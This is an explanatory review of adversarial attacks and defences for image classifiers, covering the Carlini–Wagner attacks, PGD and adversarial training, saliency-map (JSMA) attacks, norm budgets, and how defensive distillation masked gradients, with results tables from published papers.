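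The attack can also start from several random points near the original image, which reduces the risk of getting stuck in a poor local minimum. It then rounds every pixel to one of the 256 levels an image file can store. If the rounded image no longer fools the classifier, a greedy search changes one pixel at a time until it does.

The $L_\infty$ version needs a different distance term. The $L_\infty$ norm depends only on the most altered pixel, so its gradient does nothing to shrink the change to the second most altered one, and the optimiser can oscillate between the two. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes fell below it.

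### Why the penalty matters

Carlini and Wagner tried seven penalties before choosing the logit difference. They call cross-entropy, the loss used in earlier attacks, the worst performer, although in their table it succeeded on every image, while three penalties based on probabilities failed on about half. With random targets, cross-entropy needed an average distance of 4.35, the largest among the four penalties that always succeeded, compared with 3.47 for the logit difference.

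"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" explains why some loss functions give poor results in an optimisation-based attack. On a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the original image and steep near the point where the label changes. The paper reports an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ at the original and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. As a result, no fixed value of $c$, the constant that weights the loss against the distance from the original image, works throughout the search. It has to be enormous for the attack to move at all, but near the adversarial example the same value is several hundred thousand times too large, and the optimiser ignores the distance.

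This argument fits a penalty on the target's probability very well, but it fits targeted cross-entropy, $-\log p_t$, less well than they suggest. The gradient of $-\log p_t$ with respect to the target's logit is $p_t - 1$, which is close to −1 while the target is still improbable, so the attack gets a strong signal from the start. The argument also applies to the untargeted loss, $-\log p_y$, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of the right answer.

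FGSM and PGD normally use that untargeted loss. They are less sensitive to small gradients because they use only the gradient's sign. But defensive distillation, covered in a later section, can make gradients so small that the computer rounds them to exactly zero, and a zero gradient has no sign. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies numerical errors in cross-entropy gradients more generally, as a cause of overestimated robustness.

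### Results on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner compared attacks on ordinary networks, using the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. Each attack had to make the network predict a chosen wrong class, with no limit on the budget. For FGSM and the iterative method, they searched for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that worked and recorded a failure only if none did. The distances below are average $L_\infty$ sizes over the successful images.

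| Attack | MNIST, random target | CIFAR-10, random target | Hardest target, MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42%, distance 0.26 | 51%, distance 0.029 | 0% and 1% |
| Basic iterative method | 100%, distance 0.19 | 100%, distance 0.014 | 100% and 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner, $L_\infty$ | 100%, distance 0.16 | 100%, distance 0.013 | 100% and 100% |

FGSM fails on about half of the images even with unlimited $\varepsilon$ because the classifier never ranks the target class first along the single line FGSM searches. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, FGSM reached a random target for 2% of images, the iterative method for 99%, and the Carlini and Wagner attack for 100%.

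These percentages are not accuracies under attack, because in a robustness test any wrong class counts as a success, which is much easier to achieve than a specific one. When Carlini and Wagner let each attack use whichever class was easiest, FGSM succeeded on 100% of MNIST images and 99% of CIFAR-10 images. It still needed larger changes than the other two attacks, so it would have succeeded on fewer images under a fixed limit on the size of the changes.

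Most of the improvement in the table comes from recomputing the gradient. The more elaborate optimisation adds little for the $L_\infty$ norm. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, the basic iterative method even found closer examples on average (0.0078) than the Carlini and Wagner attack (0.0092).

### The saddle-point problem

Mądry and colleagues put attacks and defences into a single formula. A robust network should have a low loss even on the worst permitted version of each image, so they set out to find weights $\theta$ that solve

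$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is adversarial training. Mathematicians call this a saddle-point problem because the solution is a minimum in one set of variables and a maximum in the other. FGSM solves the inner problem crudely, by treating the loss as linear, and PGD solves it better.

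To train a network this way, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on each batch of images, then updated the weights using the gradient of the loss at the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem shows that a small step against this gradient reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily during training.

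A robustness claim would need the inner maximum in the formula to be low enough that no permitted change to an image can make the network misclassify it. PGD finds only a local maximum, a point from which no small step increases the loss, and a higher one may exist elsewhere.

### The conjecture about PGD

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that, in practice, an attack that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find much better local maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every attack of that kind.

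In one experiment, researchers ran PGD on five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from 100,000 random points per image and continuing until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image fell in a narrow range, with no outliers. The maxima were about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget, so the runs had not all converged on the same point. The pattern held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the adversarially trained ones had much lower losses.

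The second part of their evidence was how the adversarially trained networks fared against different attacks.

| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, long | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD on a logit-difference loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |

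The restarts are good evidence that PGD reaches similar maxima from different starting points, but weaker evidence that no higher maxima exist. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima were possible, and ten images is a small sample. The MNIST results also show that differences between restarts can matter. With 40 steps, going from one start to 20 reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, because some of the extra starts led to misclassified images where the first had failed.

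Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, trained a very small MNIST network, with 24 units in each hidden layer, and used formal verification to find the closest possible adversarial examples. When verification finished, the $L_\infty$ distances it found were about 12% shorter on average than those from the Carlini and Wagner attack. They read this as early support for the conjecture. But in many cases the gap was 30% or 40%, because gradient descent had moved towards a worse local minimum. Starting from random nearby points did not help much, which should worry testers who rely on restarts.

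### Where restarts disagree

A year later, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) described networks on which different restarts gave very different results. It studied defences that add a term to the training loss to keep logits small or similar across images, and that had looked robust against PGD with its usual settings. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images at a budget of 0.3.

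| Training method | PGD, 40 small steps | PGD, 200 large steps | The same with 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The first two defences made the loss surface bumpy, with many poor local maxima where PGD got stuck. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to a high loss. Against adversarial training, the same attack reduced accuracy by only about 7 percentage points.

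These results are consistent with the conjecture in a narrow sense, because the attack that finally broke the defences was still PGD. But people had concluded from the conjecture that surviving an ordinary PGD run is good evidence of robustness. That was wrong for these networks, where such a run overstated their robustness by more than 50 points. The concentration of losses that Mądry and colleagues observed is a property of particular networks, so a tester cannot assume it for a new defence.

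### High loss and wrong labels

A second weakness is that PGD maximises the cross-entropy loss, which does not always determine whether the predicted label is right. With ten classes, a loss below 0.69 means the correct class has a probability above 1/2, so the label must be right. A loss above 2.30 means that probability is below 1/10, so some other class must have a higher one and the label is wrong. Between these values, the label can be right or wrong.

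Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example from this middle range. They perturbed one image in two ways, both within 8/255. The first had a loss of 1.196. The network gave the correct class a probability of 30% and no other class more than 20%, so the attack failed. The second had a lower loss, 1.057, but the network gave one wrong class 57% and the correct class 35%, so the attack succeeded. An attack that kept the image with the highest loss would have discarded the successful one. Their attack first reduces the probability of the correct class and then concentrates the remaining probability on one wrong class.

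So 100,000 runs that end at nearly the same loss could still end in different labels, and testers should be careful about judging robustness from loss curves. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) makes this point by comparing two adversarially trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Their average losses during PGD were similar at a budget of 0.1, while their accuracies under attack were 8.35% and 68.24% at a budget of 0.2. The difference in budgets weakens the comparison. At 0.1 the accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%, about as close as the loss curves.

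An attack can replace cross-entropy with the margin loss, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, which is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) show in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that even this loss can lead PGD away from a successful perturbation. Suppose a perturbation $\delta$ can range from −1 to 1. Class A's logit minus the correct one is $-1+0.9\delta$, and class B's is $-1-1.2\delta$. From a positive starting point, A has the highest wrong logit, so PGD climbs to $\delta = 1$, where A's logit is still 0.1 below the correct one. From a negative starting point, PGD climbs to $\delta = -1$, where B's logit is 0.2 above the correct one. One random start therefore succeeds half the time, and at least one of two succeeds 75% of the time. In this example, running the attack once against each wrong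 class always succeeds.

Gowal and colleagues proved that targeting each wrong class in a separate run finds the best permitted change for any linear classifier. This solves the problem described in the last section for linear models with more than two classes, but the guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks. On the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, targeting each class reduced accuracy to 44.03% on CIFAR-10 and 88.36% on MNIST. Ordinary PGD with carefully tuned settings lowered MNIST accuracy slightly further, to 88.21%. Gowal and colleagues also report that the usual settings, signed steps of fixed size on the cross-entropy loss, were suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tested over a year.

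Later work has mostly refined the choice of loss and target. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the margin loss was the most reliable single loss on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Using both in the same run lowered the measured accuracy by about one point on average. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) introduces a better way to choose which wrong classes to target, based on the assumption that networks are almost linear at the distances where adversarial examples occur. Its attack beat AutoAttack on several robust models for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

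The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks trained on PGD examples. Targeting each class reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 45.8% to 44.03%. But the conjecture gives testers little assurance about other kinds of defences, for which they most need a reliable attack.

### What the attacks cost

The number of gradients an attack calculates is a fair first measure of how much computation it needs, because it does not depend on the hardware. The counts below are per image and follow from the settings above.

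| Attack | Gradients per image |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 |
| Basic iterative method, budget 8/255 | 10 |
| PGD, 20 steps, one start | 20 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 |
| Carlini and Wagner $L_2$, one target and one start | 200,000 |
| PGD, 200 steps, 10,000 starts | 2,000,000 |

The Carlini and Wagner attack usually needs far fewer than the 10,000 steps they ran for completeness. They found that Adam came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps 92% of the time. They also reported that their $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks were roughly 10 times slower than the basic iterative method, and that no attack took more than a few minutes per image. That is a short time for someone who wants to fool a model once, but a tester with 10,000 images and nine wrong classes per image would need 1.8 billion gradients, even with 1,000 steps in each of 20 rounds.

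Cinà and colleagues compared attacks by limiting each one to 2,000 forward and backward passes, or about 1,000 gradients. They scored each attack by how close its accuracy curve came to a combined curve, built from the smallest change that any attack had found for each image, so a score of 100% means that the attack matched the best result on every image. For the $L_\infty$ norm on CIFAR-10, the basic iterative method scored 94.6%. The Carlini and Wagner attack scored 62.5%, no better than FGSM with a search over $\varepsilon$, which scored 62.9% with only 20 gradients. The limit puts an attack designed for many thousands of steps at a disadvantage, but the result shows that an attack that needs a lot of computation can be weak if the tester doesn't have enough to run it properly.

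The implementation can matter as much as the algorithm. Cinà and colleagues tested several versions of APGD, a variant of PGD that sets its own step sizes. For the $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, the original code scored about 91% on CIFAR-10 and another library's version about 26%. The library's version used five random starts by default instead of one, and ran out of its allowance before it could try smaller perturbation budgets. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so even the best missed closer adversarial examples that some other attack had found.

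## Saliency-map attacks and changes outside the tested budget

Most of the attacks in the last two sections make small changes all over an image. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) tries to fool a network by changing only a few pixels, each by as much as possible, which makes it an attack for the $L_0$ norm. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015).

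### How JSMA chooses pixels

FGSM and PGD use the gradient of the loss, which has one entry per pixel. JSMA computes the Jacobian matrix, which contains the derivative of every output with respect to every pixel. For an MNIST network with 784 pixels and ten classes, the matrix has 7,840 entries.

The attack is targeted. For a target class $t$ and a pixel $i$, it needs two numbers from the table:

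$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

The first is how fast the target's score rises as the pixel gets brighter, and the second is the same rate for all the other classes added together. The saliency score combines them:

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \alpha_i < 0 \text{ or } \beta_i > 0,\\ \alpha_i\,|\beta_i| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

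A pixel therefore gets a positive score only if brightening it raises the target's score and lowers the total of the others.

Papernot and colleagues took the derivatives from the logits because the softmax function produces extreme derivative values. This choice also keeps the second condition from being redundant. Probabilities add up to 1, so with probabilities $\beta_i$ would equal $-\alpha_i$ for every pixel, and any pixel that met the first condition would also meet the second.

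Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack looks for pairs. Papernot and colleagues give this example:

| | Target class ($\alpha$) | Other classes ($\beta$) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | fails, because $\beta$ is positive |
| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | fails, because $\alpha$ is negative |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | passes, with a score of 26.55 |

Changing the first pixel greatly raises the target class's score but also very slightly raises the scores of the other classes. Changing the second offsets that slight rise and lowers the target's score only a little. Larger groups of pixels would allow more such combinations, but the number of groups to check grows quickly with group size.

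The whole attack runs as follows.

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Add up the two $\alpha$ values and the two $\beta$ values for every pair of available pixels, and pick the pair with the highest score.
3. Set both pixels to full intensity and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the network outputs the target class, if the attack has reached its pixel limit, or if no pixels are left. Otherwise return to step 1.

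The main experiment limited changes to 14.5% of the pixels. At two pixels per round, that allows 56 rounds and 112 pixels. The attack never undoes a change, even if a later round makes it unnecessary. A second version darkens pixels instead and reverses both sign conditions.

### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked 30,000 MNIST images, trying to make the classifier label each image as each of the nine wrong digits. Of these 270,000 attempts, 97.10% succeeded. The successful attempts altered 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784, and took less than a second each. Darkening pixels worked in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

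These success rates are for targeted attacks, but they also put an upper bound on accuracy under attack. An image survives only if all nine attempts on it fail. Across the 10,000 test images, 2.95% of attempts failed, so at most 2.95% of the images survived.

The altered digits have bright specks on them, and Papernot and colleagues tested whether people could still read them. Participants recruited online classified 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly, and about 90% of altered ones when the attack had changed fewer than 14.29% of the pixels. Above that threshold, the figure fell to 71%. These results support the claim that most of the altered digits stayed readable. They don't support the researchers' conclusion that people cannot perceive the perturbation, because the researchers asked participants which digit they saw, not whether anyone had tampered with it.

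### Attacks that need fewer pixels

An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels. Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet network took images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, and they calculated that the pair search would need about $2^{36}$ (roughly 69 billion) operations per round. Without the pair search, JSMA rarely succeeded, so they recorded it as failing on every ImageNet image.

Carlini and Wagner's own $L_0$ attack works in the opposite direction from JSMA, which starts with no altered pixels and adds some. They start by letting their $L_2$ attack change every pixel. They then estimate how much each pixel's change contributed to the misclassification, reset the least useful pixel to its original value, and forbid any further change to it. They repeat this until the $L_2$ attack can no longer succeed with the remaining pixels. The table gives the average number of pixels altered to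 reach a random target class.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, $L_0$ | 16 | 13 |
| JSMA, using logits | 56 | 58 |
| JSMA, using probabilities | 45 | 110 |

On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to change about a third as many pixels as JSMA, and all three attacks compared succeeded on every image. JSMA's averages are higher here than the 32 pixels in its original paper, at least partly because Carlini and Wagner set no limit on the number of changed pixels, so the averages include the hardest cases. On ImageNet, their attack changed an average of 410 pixels to reach a random target class and 48, about 0.05% of the image, to reach any wrong class.

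Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, instead removed some of JSMA's restrictions. Their version considers every class and both directions of change in each round. On MNIST it changed 14.9 pixels on average, with an $L_2$ size of 3.04. When they changed each pixel in steps of 0.1 and by at most 0.5, the attack altered more pixels (31.5), but the $L_2$ size fell to 1.71. The success rate fell from 100% to 98.2%. So even for a single algorithm, which adversarial example is closest depends on the distance measure.

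### Why an L∞ test misses sparse changes

JSMA and FGSM search different sets of changes, so JSMA is not simply a better search for the same failures.

On a 784-pixel image with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.25, an FGSM change that moves every pixel by the full amount has an $L_2$ size of $0.25\times\sqrt{784} = 7$. A JSMA change that moves 32 pixels by 1 each has a smaller $L_2$ size, $\sqrt{32}$ or about 5.7, but its $L_\infty$ size is 1, four times the budget. The FGSM change alters all 784 pixels, so it would exceed a 32-pixel budget. Neither budget's set of permitted changes contains the other's. The two sets share only changes to at most 32 pixels by at most 0.25 each, which have an $L_2$ size of at most about 1.41.

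The common budgets for CIFAR-10 differ just as much. For each budget, the table shows how many of the 3,072 colour values an attack can move across the full range from 0 to 1, and the largest $L_2$ change it can make.

| Budget | Values that can change fully | Largest $L_2$ size |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ of 8/255 | 0 | 1.74 |
| $L_2$ of 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $L_1$ of 12 | 12 | 3.46 |
| $L_0$ of 20 pixels | 60 | 7.75 |

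An attack within the $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ budget cannot turn even one black pixel white, so no matter how thorough it is, it gives no direct evidence about what the model does when someone changes a few pixels completely.

### Two meanings of "stronger attack"

People usually call an attack stronger when it succeeds where another failed. As with Goodfellow and Papernot's examples, this can mean either that it searched the same set of changes better or that it could make changes the earlier test excluded. A tester can tell the two cases apart by measuring the successful example in the norm of the original test. If the example is within that test's budget, the original score was wrong.

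Sometimes one set of permitted changes does contain the other, and then the results can show directly that an attack searched poorly. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, took attacks with an $L_1$ budget and added a cap on the change to any single value. The uncapped attack can make every change that the capped one can, so the cap can't increase the number of images with an adversarial example. Yet on an undefended ImageNet transformer, one attack succeeded on 63.50% of the correctly classified images without a cap and on 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. The uncapped run must have missed adversarial examples for at least 3.75% of these images.

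*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) illustrates both meanings with sparse attacks on CIFAR-10 models. The attacks had a budget of 20 pixels, each of which could take any colour. The developers of the first model in the table made it robust to $L_\infty$ changes, while the second model had adversarial training on sparse changes.

| Attack | $L_\infty$-trained model | Sparse-trained model |
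|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| σ-zero | 18.8% | 85.8% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 5.2% | 61.3% |
| Gradient-guided Random Search | 3.1% | 58.0% |

All the figures in a column are upper bounds on the same quantity, so the differences within it come entirely from the quality of the search. GreedyPixel sets pixels one at a time in an order fixed at the start, and a tester who used only that attack would have overestimated the first model's accuracy by 45 points. The difference between the columns comes from the models. Under the best attack, the five $L_\infty$-trained models in the study had accuracies of 3.1% to 8.5%.

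The same work explains why it is hard to find the right few pixels to change. A pixel that jumps from black to white moves too far for a gradient's linear extrapolation to be reliable. On nine defended CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On the two models with adversarial training on sparse changes, it was negative. JSMA relies on such predictions and keeps every change it makes. Gradient-guided Random Search uses the gradient only to suggest which pixels to swap, then runs the model and keeps the swap only if the margin falls. A version that accepted every swap left 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more of the images correctly classified.

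Sparse adversarial training can also make a model look more robust than it is when the test uses the same kind of attack as the training. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), a CIFAR-100 model with a budget of 10 pixels had 56.8% accuracy under a gradient attack of the kind used in its training, but 41.6% under a random search that uses no gradients.

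### The same models under several norms

Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 20 CIFAR-10 models under three norms, using 1,000 images per norm. Five of the models had been adversarially trained on different kinds of perturbation.

| Norm used in training | $L_1$ of 12 | $L_2$ of 0.5 | $L_\infty$ of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 11.3% | 71.1% | 67.8% |
| $L_2$ | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
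| $L_1$ | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
| $L_0$ (120 pixels) | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

The columns are easier to interpret than the rows because every model in a column faces the same budget. Across a row, the budgets differ, so the first model's low $L_1$ figure could partly mean that an $L_1$ budget of 12 is generous. The order of the models changes from one column to the next. The $L_1$-trained model scores 40.7 points higher than the $L_\infty$-trained one in the first column and 32.3 points lower in the last.

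The model in the last row is the most extreme case. It and another model with similar training have no measurable robustness at the usual $L_\infty$ budget, although both rank among the best four for $L_0$ changes. The model that ranks first for $L_\infty$ comes 13th for $L_0$, 14th for $L_1$ and 16th for $L_2$. These rankings use whole accuracy curves, so they don't depend on a single budget.

A tester who cares about several kinds of change can count an image as correct only if it survives attacks in every norm. A model's score then cannot exceed the lowest figure in its row, so it is at most 11.3% for the $L_\infty$-trained model and 43.1% for the $L_2$-trained one. The model trained on all three norms at once did not have the best result in any column or the highest of these limits.

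Greater robustness in one norm doesn't always reduce robustness in the others, though. On ImageNet, three models by the same developers ranked near the top in all four norms. One of them had 51.3% accuracy for $L_\infty$, 34.3% for $L_2$ and 40.9% for $L_1$ at the usual ImageNet budgets.

Some evaluations now routinely include several norms. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) runs four attacks in each of the $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms and also tests common image corruptions, to see which design choices help against changes that were not part of a model's training.

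### Transformed perturbations

An attacker can also alter a standard perturbation before adding it to an image. In *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) did this by slightly transforming FGSM perturbations. Models that withstood AutoAttack and performed well against standard FGSM were vulnerable to this variant. Amerehi and Healy suggest that current defences "may generalize poorly beyond their assumed threat models", meaning the changes that defenders assumed an attacker could make.

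Whether this is a failure outside the budget depends on the transformation. Moving a perturbation sideways by a few pixels only rearranges its values, so its largest value does not grow. If the moved perturbation fools a model, it is still within the original $L_\infty$ budget, and the model's AutoAttack score was too high. A transformation that enlarges some values may exceed the budget, in which case the score can still be correct. The first case calls for a better attack, and the second for a test that covers more perturbations.

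### Judging a defence within its own budget

When a defence fails on changes outside the tested budget, its defenders can reasonably reply that it should be judged only on the budget it claims. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, 2025) defines robust accuracy relative to a way of measuring a change and a limit on its size, and the term has no definite meaning without both.

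Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack their adversarially trained MNIST model with changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, ignored that limit, which they thought "imposes an unrealistic constraint on the attacker". They made images to fool three undefended networks, minimising a mixture of the $L_1$ and $L_2$ sizes of the changes, and then tried these images on the defended model. In one setting, 94.5% of the images fooled it. The largest pixel change in each image averaged 0.97, far above the 0.3 limit, but the total change was about an eighth of what PGD made with a budget of 0.8, and Sharma and Chen argued that their images looked less distorted.

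These results are consistent with the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported, because they claimed robustness only up to 0.3, but they show that the model is not robust to small changes in general. Budgets are usually chosen so that people still see the same object, which is also true of many sparse changes. In Papernot and colleagues' experiment, readers still recognised about 90% of digits with up to a seventh of the pixels altered. A defender can reasonably exclude such changes, but then has to state the norm and the budget with every claim of robustness.

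A defender also cannot cover sparse changes simply by raising the $L_\infty$ budget until it includes them. When Sharma and Chen retrained the same kind of model with larger budgets, its accuracy on unmodified digits fell from 98.16% at 0.3 to 11.35% at 0.4, which is about as good as guessing.

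## Defensive distillation and vanishing gradients

FGSM, PGD and JSMA all use gradients to choose how to change an image. If a model's gradients are useless, these attacks can fail on an image that has adversarial examples well within the budget. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and others named this problem gradient masking. One example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. Its output stays constant until it jumps to another class, so the gradient doesn't show an attack which way to change the image, but the classifier can still misclassify slightly altered images.

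Defensive distillation is the simplest case of gradient masking in a neural network, because the gradients disappear through rounding.

### Training at a high temperature

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. A large network labels the training images with its own probabilities, and a smaller one learns to reproduce them. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) turned this into a defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They gave both networks the same architecture and used a softmax function with an extra constant, the temperature $T$:

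$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. With two classes and logits of 5 and 0, the probabilities are 99.3% and 0.7% at $T = 1$, but 51.2% and 48.8% at $T = 100$.

The training has four steps.

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at temperature $T$.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at $T$, and record its probabilities. These are the soft labels.
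3. Train a second network to reproduce the soft labels, again at $T$.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

A badly written 7 might get a soft label of 60% for "7" and 40% for "1". Papernot and colleagues argued that training on an ordinary label makes the network overconfident about such an image, while a soft label includes the information that the two digits look alike. They expected soft labels to produce a smoother classifier. They also showed that, for fixed logits, the derivatives of the probabilities shrink as $T$ grows. Their intuition was that the weights would preserve this lower sensitivity after step 4, but they said this needed further formal analysis.

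### The original results

To test the defence, Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA on 100 images from each dataset. For each image, the attack tried to reach each of the nine wrong classes, changing at most 112 pixel values per attempt. The table gives the share of the 900 attempts on each dataset that succeeded.

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
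| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At temperature $T = 100$, only four attack attempts on MNIST succeeded. Distillation changed clean accuracy by less than 1.4 points, so the protection seemed to have almost no downside.

Papernot and colleagues wrote that the defence "does not start an arms race between defenders and attackers". They reasoned that the existing attacks were designed to be nearly optimal against any model, so it was unclear how attackers could benefit from knowing about the distillation. They warned that FGSM and the L-BFGS attack, which they had not tried, might still work. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then tested FGSM on MNIST in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. At a budget of 0.3, the attack's success rate fell from 88.03% on the ordinary network to less than 1.5% on the network distilled at $T = 100$.

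### How the gradient becomes zero

The argument about fixed logits fails because training at a high temperature changes the logits. At $T = 100$, a network needs a gap of 500 between two logits to reach the 99.3% confidence that an ordinary network reaches with a gap of 5. Training therefore makes the logits about 100 times larger. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at $T = 100$. After step 4, the softmax no longer divides these logits by 100.

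With two classes, the effect on an attack is easy to calculate. Let $z_y$ be the correct class's logit, $z_w$ the wrong one's, and $g = z_y - z_w$ the gap. The gradient of the loss $-\log p_y$ with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla L = p_w\,(\nabla z_w - \nabla z_y), \qquad p_w = \frac{e^{-g}}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

With a gap of 5, $p_w$ is 0.0067. That makes the gradient small, but FGSM uses only its sign, so the attack works normally. With a gap of 500, $p_w$ is about $e^{-500}$, or $7\times10^{-218}$. Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so the computer stores $p_w$ as zero. Every entry of the gradient is then zero, and so is its sign. FGSM computes $x + \varepsilon\cdot 0$ and returns the original image.

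The tester then runs the model on an unmodified image and records the correct answer as a failed attack. If this happens throughout the test set, accuracy under FGSM equals clean accuracy at any perturbation budget.

In this two-class case, $p_w$ rounds to zero once the gap exceeds about 104, far less than 500. At the training temperature of 100, that gap corresponds to a confidence of 74%, so the gradient vanishes for every image that the network classifies above that confidence.

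The original evaluation of defensive distillation contained a sign of vanishing gradients. At $T = 100$, the average size of the gradient entries was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic, which starts to lose precision below about $10^{-38}$. They interpreted the tiny gradients as evidence of a smoother and therefore more robust network.

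The probabilities are almost flat around most images, but the label depends on which logit is largest, and dividing every logit by the same positive number never changes that. Returning to temperature 1 in step 4 therefore affects the attacks but cannot change the label of any image. In exact arithmetic, the network has the same adversarial examples at temperature 1 as at temperature 100. If distillation improves true robust accuracy at all, the improvement must come from training on soft labels.

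### Attacks that broke the defence

Carlini and Wagner (2016) published the first of their two refutations in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They learned from the defence's developers that the original test had used a variant of JSMA that differentiates the probabilities instead of the logits. Distillation saturates the probabilities, pushing one so close to 1 that changes in the logits hardly affect it.

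Carlini and Wagner kept the probabilities but divided the logits by $T$ before applying the softmax, which restored usable derivatives. They also scored each pixel by a difference instead of a product, and searched single pixels instead of pairs. On MNIST at $T = 100$, the modified attack reached its target class 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They acknowledged that the comparison was not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but these results are no evidence that distillation made the network harder to fool.

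Their second refutation used the three attacks they had designed for the $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms. These attacks minimise a difference between logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect them. All three succeeded on every image, with and without distillation. The table gives the average size of the change needed to reach a random target class.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
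|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

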